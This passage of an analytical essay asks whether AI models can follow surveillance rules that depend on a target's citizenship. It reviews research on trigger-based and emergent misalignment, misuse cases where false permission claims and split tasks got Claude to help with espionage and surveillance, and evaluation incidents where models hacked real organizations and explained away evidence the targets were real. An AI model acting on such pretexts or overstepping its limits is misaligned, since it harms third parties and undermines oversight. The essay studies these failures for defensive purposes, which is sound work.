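| Gemma 4 E4B | 6% → 13% | 4% → 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% → 0.4% | 0% → 0.6% |

Apertus is a Swiss model, and French and German are both official languages of Switzerland, but the line had a large effect in only one of the two languages. The researchers checked the German answers by hand and confirmed that the model was helping.

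They also had the models extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments, in three languages. Adding the line raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German, where it had raised Llama's refusals most in the first test. The effect therefore depends on the combination of model, language and task, and results from one combination don't predict the others.

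The line described the user, so it shouldn't have affected a rule about targets. A developer who writes "you assist intelligence analysts bound by FISA" would have to check every language the analysts use.

### Behavior that appears only under a condition

The analyst's rule has the form "do this only if that is true". Researchers have trained many models on rules of this form, mostly to study bad behavior that stays hidden until something in the prompt, called a trigger, activates it. These experiments can show whether a model limits the behavior to the condition the developer chose.

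Much of this work grew out of a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that a model trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis. They called this emergent misalignment. In one variant, they trained a model on 90 harmless facts from Hitler's biography, such as his favorite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 Hitler examples all asked for answers in a distinctive format. After training, the model often took on Hitler's persona when a prompt asked for that format, and otherwise behaved normally.

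In another 2025 variant, users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the misbehavior seemed to disappear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested such models with prompts that resembled the training data. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

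#### When the condition holds

A model can learn to show a behavior almost only when its trigger is present, even on questions unlike those in training. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models entirely on bad medical advice. Every example told the model to put its answer between a particular pair of tags, so the training included no examples of good behavior without the tags. On unrelated questions, the models gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time with that instruction and at most 1% of the time without it.

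The separation was weaker for bad financial advice, where the models misbehaved 6% to 16% of the time without the trigger. Saxena's explanation is that so much general knowledge involves money that a model has trouble separating the two. Much general knowledge involves nationality too, so a rule about Americans may resemble the financial advice more than the medical advice in how often it affects cases it shouldn't.

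#### When it leaks

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The model had extended a condition about fish recipes to other prompts related to the sea.

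A model trained to apply a rule to American citizens might also apply it to non-citizens who studied in Boston or get paid in dollars, which would cause false alarms.

It would be more dangerous if the trained behavior leaked into the opposite condition. In a further experiment with the Hitler data, the researchers added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. Most of the trained models nearly always claimed to be Hitler with this prompt and almost never without it. But the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the persona at substantial rates. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies of the model never took on the persona and others did so 90% of the time, though the copies differed only in the random numbers used in training.

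"The target is a U.S. person" and "the target is not a U.S. person" also differ by only one word. A developer should test negated descriptions directly, and on several trained copies of the model, because one copy could pass by luck.

For a different system prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, the persona returned only with prompts very close to the original. Dubiński and colleagues warn that two prompts can only illustrate what might happen.

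#### What reduces leakage

In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. After training on its own answers, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time under the exact training prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also stopped prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning from having any effect. The method didn't work reliably for every model. But López-Ávila and colleagues also found that training on a model's own helpful answers, instead of another model's, reduced needless refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%. For the analyst's rule, the developer should probably let the model write its own example answers, then keep only the correct ones.

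*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries a more direct remedy by putting the old trigger back into the prompt and training the model to answer as if the trigger weren't there. A developer could do the same with cues that shouldn't matter, such as the language of the request or the analyst's job title.

#### Meaning or wording?

A trigger phrase can become less effective when its wording differs from that used in training. When Saxena rephrased the instruction about tags, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.8% to 11.2% with one new wording and 10.0% with another. But in another test, where the trigger was an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck", versions that replaced "looks" with "quacks" or "walks" worked at least as well.

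I think Saxena's conclusion that the models respond to meaning is too strong, because the rephrased instructions still contained the same tags and the same duck. "Born in Ohio" and "US citizen" share no words, so a rule about nationality needs a much harder test.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used conditions that depend more clearly on meaning. One model quotes Voldemort only when the user is obsessive about Harry Potter, not when the user merely mentions the books. Another slants its answer only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. The training data included prompts that almost meet the condition.

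The researchers look for such behavior by measuring how much a model's internal activity differs from that of a reference model that imitates it on ordinary prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the score was 204 when a prompt met the condition and about 4 for near misses. For the model with two conditions, the corresponding scores were 7.0 and 3.7, so the boundary was much less sharp.

The analyst's rule also has two conditions, a restricted action and a protected target. But these scores measure activity inside one model for each behavior, not how often that model gave the wrong answer.

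### Why a fact is harder than a phrase

A rule such as "refuse if the request contains the word *bluebird*" depends on information that is always in the model's input, and a one-line program could check whether the word is there.

The rule depends on the target's actual citizenship, which a request may express in many ways or leave out. In training, the model sees only words associated with citizenship, such as "green card" or "born in Ohio", and has to work out what they have in common. The target's status can also change over time, so if the student in Chicago becomes a permanent resident on Tuesday, the same request that was allowed on Monday becomes forbidden.

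Indirect references add another step. To decide whether it may track "the man who won last year's marathon", a model has to identify the winner, find out his citizenship and then apply the rule. Researchers call the first two steps two-hop reasoning, because the second depends on the answer to the first.

Models often fail to answer questions that combine two facts, even when they can recall each fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier work that found this failure, in which models sometimes retrieved the linking person or thing and then didn't use it. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed up to 18% of multilingual two-hop questions even though they had answered both parts correctly. As a rough illustration, a model that identifies the winner 90% of the time, gives his citizenship correctly 90% of the time and combines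 the two facts correctly 82% of the time would get about 66% of such targets right.

The problem is worst when the model has to answer immediately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years. The models scored at least 99% on one-step questions. When they had to go through a second person without writing anything down, only the largest models (8 billion parameters) reached about 50%, and most of the others were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text, about a page, removed most of the advantage. Today's leading models are much larger and may do better.

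Held-out cases can be even harder. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained small models on artificial facts and asked two-hop questions whose linking entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard model answered almost none of them correctly. By analogy, a model could learn to handle indirect references to hundreds of Americans and still fail on a person it can identify as American but who never appeared in such a question during training.

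*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that training can teach this skill, but only with a great deal of data. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the models of the time tended to guess at random when a prompt contained distracting statements. An archive of someone's emails consists almost entirely of such statements.

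The obvious remedy is to have the model write down who the target is and look up the person's status before deciding. This makes each step visible text, which brings the rule closer to the *bluebird* case. A lookup also works for private individuals, whose citizenship is unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

### Long conversations, tools and late discoveries

In a long conversation, the model may have the fact it needs but fail to connect it to the request. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests for this problem. It states a constraint early, continues with unrelated messages, and later makes a harmless-looking request to which the constraint applies. The constraint and the request usually share few words, so a search for similar text is unlikely to connect them.

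An analyst might mention in message 3 that Daniel's green card arrived in March, then ask the model in message 150 to put "the Tuesday courier's" stops in order. If Daniel is the courier, the model has to remember that he has a green card, connect him to the courier, and recognize that the ordered stops are a location history. Keeping a short list of the people in the conversation, with their status and any aliases, would help more than repeating the rule.

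Agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, can also lose information about the target when a lead model divides the work among other models. One of these worker models might receive 40 card payments and a request to add the shops' addresses, while only the lead model has the information that the cardholder is American. The worker can't apply the rule unless its task includes the target's status.

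The worker may also respond differently when its user is another AI. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user said it was an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shift power and rose by 43% for the control requests. The tests used single messages and no tools, but the results suggest that a false-alarm rate measured with human users may underestimate the rate in a team of agents.

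Late discoveries matter more for an agent because it has already acted. By the time an immigration record shows that the target is a permanent resident, the agent may have saved half a timeline in a shared folder and sent a list of addresses to another agent. It then has to stop, find and quarantine those files, and alert whoever received them, much as the NSA has to decide what to purge. Requiring a status check before any other tool runs would prevent many of these cases but add one lookup per target.

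### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would be to train a model on 20 of 30 nationalities and hold out the other 10. The system prompt in each training example would name one nationality as protected, perhaps Kenyans in one example and French citizens in the next. After training, the prompt would name one of the 10 held-out nationalities, which the model had not seen in this role. Researchers should repeat the test with several random splits, because the rule might be easier to follow for some nationalities than for others.

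Legal status needs the same kind of test. A model could be trained on cases about citizens and permanent residents, then tested on cases that also include companies or noncitizen nationals, with those terms defined in the prompt.

The test would reveal the target's status in several ways:

- a fixed code, such as "status: P";
- a plain label, such as "a Bolivian citizen";
- a description that doesn't name the nationality, such as "naturalized in La Paz in 2015";
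- an indirect reference to someone whom another document describes;
- a record that a tool returns halfway through the task.

Comparing the code with the other four would show how much accuracy the model loses by having to work with facts. The researchers would also ask the model for each target's status in a separate conversation, to find out whether it failed to recognize the person or recognized them but failed to act on it. Other requests would contain no information about status, and the model should respond to those with a question.

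Each request would come as a counterfactual pair, in English and in two languages not used in training. Writing 100 pairs for each combination of ten nationalities, three languages and five ways of revealing status would give 30,000 requests per model. PowerBench collected more than 16 times as many responses. With the ten nationalities pooled, the test would measure a miss rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, if the rate is similar across nationalities.

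Researchers should also run the same test on the untrained model with the rule in its prompt, because training might improve the familiar cases and make the new ones worse. They should check, too, that the trained model can still do its job. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier model that was trained to answer only yes or no and could no longer explain its decisions. They found that training on pairs of better and worse answers generally changed a model less than training it to imitate examples.

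The two kinds of error have to stay separate in the results, because they point to different faults:

| Misses on the new protected group | False alarms on everyone else | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | The model applies the rule in the prompt |
| Many | Few | It treats unfamiliar groups as unprotected |
| Few | Many | It refuses whenever nationality comes up |
| Many | Many | It follows habits from training and ignores the prompt |

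Overall accuracy on the paired requests doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. A model gets 70% right if it fails to refuse 60% of the requests about protected targets but never refuses wrongly, or if it refuses every request about protected targets but also 60% of the requests about everyone else. The first model needs more examples of unfamiliar groups that the rule protects, and the second needs more examples of foreigners it may help to track.

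## What happens when the target is misdescribed, and can outside checks help?

A model could pass all of those tests and still help track an American, because it applies its rule to a description of the target. If the analyst describes an American woman as "a Bolivian citizen" and nothing else in the request suggests otherwise, the model has no reason to refuse.

### Why users have a reason to lie

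If a rule protects only Americans, a user can falsely describe a woman from Ohio as a foreigner, and the model may then compile a location history that it would otherwise have refused to produce. She isn't part of the conversation, so she can't correct the claim.

Lies also make the model less useful to honest users. Suppose analysts send 1,000 tracking requests, of which 100 concern Americans, and helping to track an American is 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing a request about a foreigner. The model should then refuse whenever the chance that the target is American is above about 4.8%. If the analysts label 20 of the Americans as foreign, 2.2% of the 920 requests labeled "foreign" concern Americans, so the model should help with all 920. If they mislabel more than 45, the share exceeds the threshold, and a model with no other evidence should refuse every request labeled "foreign". With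 60 mislabeled, the share is 6.3% (60 of 960), and the model should refuse all 960 requests even though 900 of the labels are true.

The rule itself will probably increase the number of lies about who the target is, because nobody needs to mislabel a target before the rule exists. If a developer checks the labels before introducing the rule, they will be more accurate than they will be once the model starts refusing.

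### Lies, omissions and changed definitions

Users can also misdescribe a target without lying:

| Form | What the analyst or his agency does | Is anything in the request false? |
|---|---|---|
| False status | He writes that an American is foreign. | Yes |
| Omitted status | He pastes in her card payments and doesn't mention that she is American. | No |
| Split task | He has one conversation put the payments in order and another find the shops' addresses, then joins the lists himself. | No |
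| Redefined category | His agency rules that everyone in her campaign group is an agent of a foreign power, and he repeats the ruling. | Not by the agency's definition |

A redefined category is the hardest to detect, because the label will match the agency's own records. The redefinition may also be lawful on its face if the agency has the power to make it.

### False claims of permission

AI developers have published several cases of misdescribed targets, though few depend on the target's nationality. In the clearest cases, users falsely claimed that the target had consented. A security firm may break into the network of a client that hired it to find weaknesses, but the same break-in is a crime if the owner hasn't consented. Developers choose which cases to publish and see only what happens on their own models, so their reports can't show how often such claims succeed.

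In September 2025, Anthropic detected that a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored was using Claude to attack companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. They targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which slowed the attackers. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

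Three months later, someone began using Claude to attack Mexican government agencies. The attacks lasted about a month and ended in the theft of a huge amount of tax and voter data, according to research by the security company Gambit reported in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Claude refused at first but later complied. According to a social media post in Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, the user presented the work as a bug bounty, in which an organization invites outsiders to look for flaws. Anthropic banned the accounts.

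Claude could not have confirmed the permission from the conversation in either case. Real testers make the same claim, so refusing everyone who makes it would also block lawful work.

Users can also lie about themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone in China who posed as an American defense manufacturer while using Claude to draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic thinks the intended customer was the Chinese navy.

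Users sometimes ask the model to write the false label itself. A Russian-run influence operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. If Claude had complied, the accusation could later have reached another model as a news report, with no sign of its origin.

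### Targets who never appear in the request

A user who wants a surveillance tool doesn't have to mention a target. Two units that Anthropic links to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts to build such tools. One of them belonged to an organization that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software.

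Splitting a task can hide its purpose as well as its target. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. It was less consistent when he split the work into smaller pieces that looked like ordinary web development. The operators in the 2025 campaign also divided their attacks into technical tasks that seemed legitimate on their own.

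A developer could look for split tasks by comparing a user's conversations. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that the people behind such operations may use different AI models at different stages, in which case no single developer has the whole task in its records.

### When an institution changes the category

Chinese security offices had little need to disguise their targets, because the state already had hostile labels for them. In one operation that Anthropic shut down, users compiled files on Catholic cardinals, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, including private citizens. They told Claude to use the state's terms, calling Falun Gong an "evil cult" and the Tibetan administration in exile illegal and separatist.

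In another operation, a local state security bureau's daily reports treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organizations as hostile forces. A police academy student with links to the same operation got Claude to write guidance that named ten private citizens to intercept, question or monitor. Claude had refused an earlier request for a similar report.

If a rule allowed surveillance of terrorists and protected everyone else, labels like these would remove peaceful advocates from its protection. The users could also produce official documents to support the labels. Anthropic's actual rule prohibits surveillance without consent whoever the target is, so the labels shouldn't have mattered. We can't tell from these cases whether the labels made Claude more willing to help, because there are no matching requests without them.

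A category can also be accurate for some people and then be applied to others it doesn't fit. A third Chinese operation tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria, which China designates as terrorist. The same users also monitored unarmed journalists in the Uyghur diaspora.

An institution can change the procedure without changing the definition of the target. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. According to Anthropic, the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. The design reclassified that part as a "national pipeline", where the warrant requirement was off by default and records never expired.

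### A false description that nobody intended

The most detailed evidence on how a model handles a false description comes from an accident in 2026, when Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills. In each exercise, the model had to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected, so some of the models attacked real organizations.

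Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found break-ins at three organizations. A later search found a fourth incident. In effect, Anthropic had told its models that every target was unprotected.

Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security company's leaked credentials to get into that company's database.

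Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run separately, and they took 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly drew that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run, adding stronger hints that the target was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replies that acknowledged the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with publishing about as often as before.

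The model behaved very differently when a line in the data stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. It never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After these experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Similarly, a model halfway through a timeline of the woman from Ohio might explain away her American passport because the task isn't finished and the user said she was Bolivian.

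The comparison is limited because these were hacking exercises, the models ran without the usual safeguards, and their instructions didn't list which systems they could attack. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident: Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

### What each outside check can stop

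Since a model can't reliably see through a false description, a developer or agency might add checks that don't depend on the user's word:

| Check | False status | Omitted status | Split task | Redefined category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status labels from a trusted source | Stops it if the system can match the person to a record | Same | Only if the label stays with every piece | No |
| Access controls and masking | Stops it for data inside the system | Same | Mostly, for the same data | No |
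| Verified users | Stops lies about the user and discourages others | Little effect | Makes the pieces easier to connect | No |
| Human review | If the reviewer can check other records | Same | Only if the reviewer sees all the pieces | Only if the reviewer is independent |
| Logs and audits | Finds it afterwards | Same, if auditors can establish the status | Afterwards, if one developer has all the pieces | Only if the auditor is independent |

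Adding guard models helps less than one might expect from the number of layers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that guards tend to catch requests that the model would refuse anyway, so the layers don't fail independently.

#### Labels from a trusted source

With trusted labels, the model gets a person's citizenship status from software instead of from the analyst. The software looks the person up in an immigration or citizenship database and attaches the status to the record, along with its source and date, in a form the analyst can't edit. If the analyst writes "Bolivian" and the label reads "U.S. citizen, passport issued 2021", the model should follow the label.

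The Mythos 5 replays suggest that such a label should state the status outright, since a plain statement changed the model's behavior and hints didn't. They also suggest that the label should appear immediately before the model acts. When the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems the model could touch, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. A label at the top of a long conversation may therefore have little effect by the time the model reaches the last few payments.

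Labels don't help when the software can't match the data to a person. If the analyst pastes in payments with no name or account number, the person's status is unknown, and the model needs a default. A trusted label can also be wrong, and the model may have less reason to question it than a user's claim. For example, the false statement in Anthropic's hacking exercises came from Anthropic.

The developer should give the model an acceptable way to stop when a label and the other evidence conflict. In one exercise, an internal Anthropic research model's assigned target had gone offline, and the model went looking for it and broke into other people's systems. When Anthropic replayed the exercise and told the model it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that the target was offline.

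#### Access controls and masking

An agency can also remove protected people's records, or mask their names, before giving the model any data. If the woman's payments aren't in the data, the analyst can't get them by calling her Bolivian or by splitting his request into ten parts.

The hacking exercises show that telling a model about a limit does not enforce it. The models reached the internet even though they had been told there was no internet access. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

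These controls cover only data that passes through them. The analyst could still paste in a file from elsewhere, or ask the model to write a program and then run it on records the model never receives. The filter also makes mistakes about who is American, and masking the woman's name leaves other details that could identify her.

Sometimes the analyst needs the protected records, for example because a court has approved surveillance of an American. Software could release that person's data once it has confirmed the order with the court's own system, rather than relying on an order number from the analyst, who could make one up.

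#### Verified users

Checking users' identities would have made the 2025 campaign harder, since the attackers would have needed proof that they worked for security firms. It would also have hindered an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news.

But someone who really works for a security firm can still attack a company that never hired the firm. For security testing, the developer could ask the target company to confirm its consent, perhaps by placing a code on its website. This doesn't work for surveillance, which has to stay secret from the target.

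Verification also fails if someone steals a verified user's credentials. One hacker who attacked European political parties and media ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen access keys. Anthropic notes that stolen keys help hide the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the keys' rightful owner.

For an agency, the main benefit is probably deterrence. The analyst may be less willing to write "Bolivian" if his name is permanently attached to the request.

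#### Human review

A reviewer, human or automated, with only the analyst's request has no more information about the target than the model does. To catch a false description of the target, the reviewer needs separate access to records and enough time to check them. Anthropic ran a new monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, on the incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

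Human reviewers also can't keep up with an agent. At its peak, the 2025 campaign made several requests per second. At two per second, with one minute to review each, an agency would need 120 people working without a break. It would have to reserve human review for a few actions, such as starting to track someone new or sending a finished timeline outside the team.

Software can flag these moments to a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone. A similar check could pause the analyst's request when his description of a person conflicts with the label on that person's record.

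#### Logs and later audits

Logs are the best way to catch a split task, because an auditor can reassemble the pieces. Logs can also discourage lying, even if auditors check only a small sample. If auditors check 5% of requests at random and recognize every lie they see, an analyst who lies 20 times has a 64% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance is lower if some of the lies are hard to disprove, as a false claim about citizenship often would be.

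Audits come too late for the person affected. The fourth hacking incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first review missed a set of transcripts that turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other cases as serious. Two of the three organizations in the first review hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third when it published its account.

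Logs of a model's conversations should include the analyst's evidence for each label, as the NSA's targeting records do for a target's location. Without that evidence, an auditor who sees a target labeled "Bolivian" can't tell whether the analyst looked it up, guessed or lied.

### When the labeler is the one the rule restrains

All these checks depend on whoever supplies the labels wanting them to be right. Suppose the agency decides that the woman's campaign group is working for a foreign power and changes the status of the group's 3,000 members. The labels will then match the database, the filter will release the members' records, and reviewers will find that the analyst followed the rules.

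This could easily arise under the Pentagon's agreements, because the Department is far more likely than OpenAI to have access to records of who is American. If the Department supplies the labels, the model can still catch mistakes and stop an individual analyst who acts against his superiors' wishes. This matters because individual staff ran many of the FBI's improper searches. But the model can't restrain the Department's leaders if they change the labels.

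The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the agency decide. FISA requires a court to decide whether an American may be an agent of a foreign power, so an agency can't settle the question by adding a database entry. A developer could likewise write the legal definition into the model's instructions and accept exceptions only from the court. The model should then keep treating the 3,000 members as Americans, whatever else the agency calls them.

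Outside auditors could also watch for changes in the share of people who have each label. If 2% of the people in a database have protected status in May and 0.5% have it in June, either the data has changed or somebody has changed the definition. The auditors would need access to the database and someone outside the agency to report to.

None of this works if the institution runs everything itself. The Malian system runs its models on its own computers. Anthropic could ban the consultant, but the ban had no effect on the software he had already built. No outside developer can restore the warrant check or find out how often the intelligence service runs a search without a warrant.

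### A rule that protects everyone

The alternative is to forbid the action whoever the target is, so that misstating the target's nationality or redefining a category would not change whether the rule applies. This would also address the objection that foreigners deserve the same privacy.

In the example of 1,000 requests, a universal rule would block lawful work by refusing all 900 requests about foreigners. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, those refusals do as much harm as 45 misses. The universal rule is therefore better only if analysts would mislabel more than 45 of the 100 Americans. Labels from a trusted source make the target-dependent rule work better because they reduce the number of successful lies.

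But this calculation assumes that the model follows a universal rule perfectly, and Claude didn't in the Chinese, Iranian and Malian surveillance cases. Anthropic's policy prohibited what those users were doing, whoever their targets were. Claude still helped, sometimes after refusing and sometimes over many sessions without objecting. To follow the policy, it needed to recognize surveillance and keep refusing, and a broader rule doesn't improve either ability.

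Users can also relabel the action when relabeling the target would not help. The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. Anthropic reports that when Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept the scores.

Most rules meant to apply to every target still have exceptions that depend on the target. Anthropic prohibits *non-consensual* surveillance, so the model still has to establish whether the target has agreed. A ban on breaking into anyone's computers would block legitimate security testing, and an exception for companies that have hired a tester would let attackers pose as legitimate testers, as they did in 2025.

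How much legitimate use a universal rule blocks therefore depends on the action. Few people have a lawful reason to ask for a list of peaceful protesters to intercept and question, so a developer can forbid that for every target and block very little legitimate use. Sorting card payments by date is routine work for accountants, fraud investigators and people checking their own spending, so banning it would be absurd. Tracking one person for a month falls in between. If a developer forbids it for everyone, the agency will have to track the foreign official without the model or ask for an exception, which will again depend on who he is.
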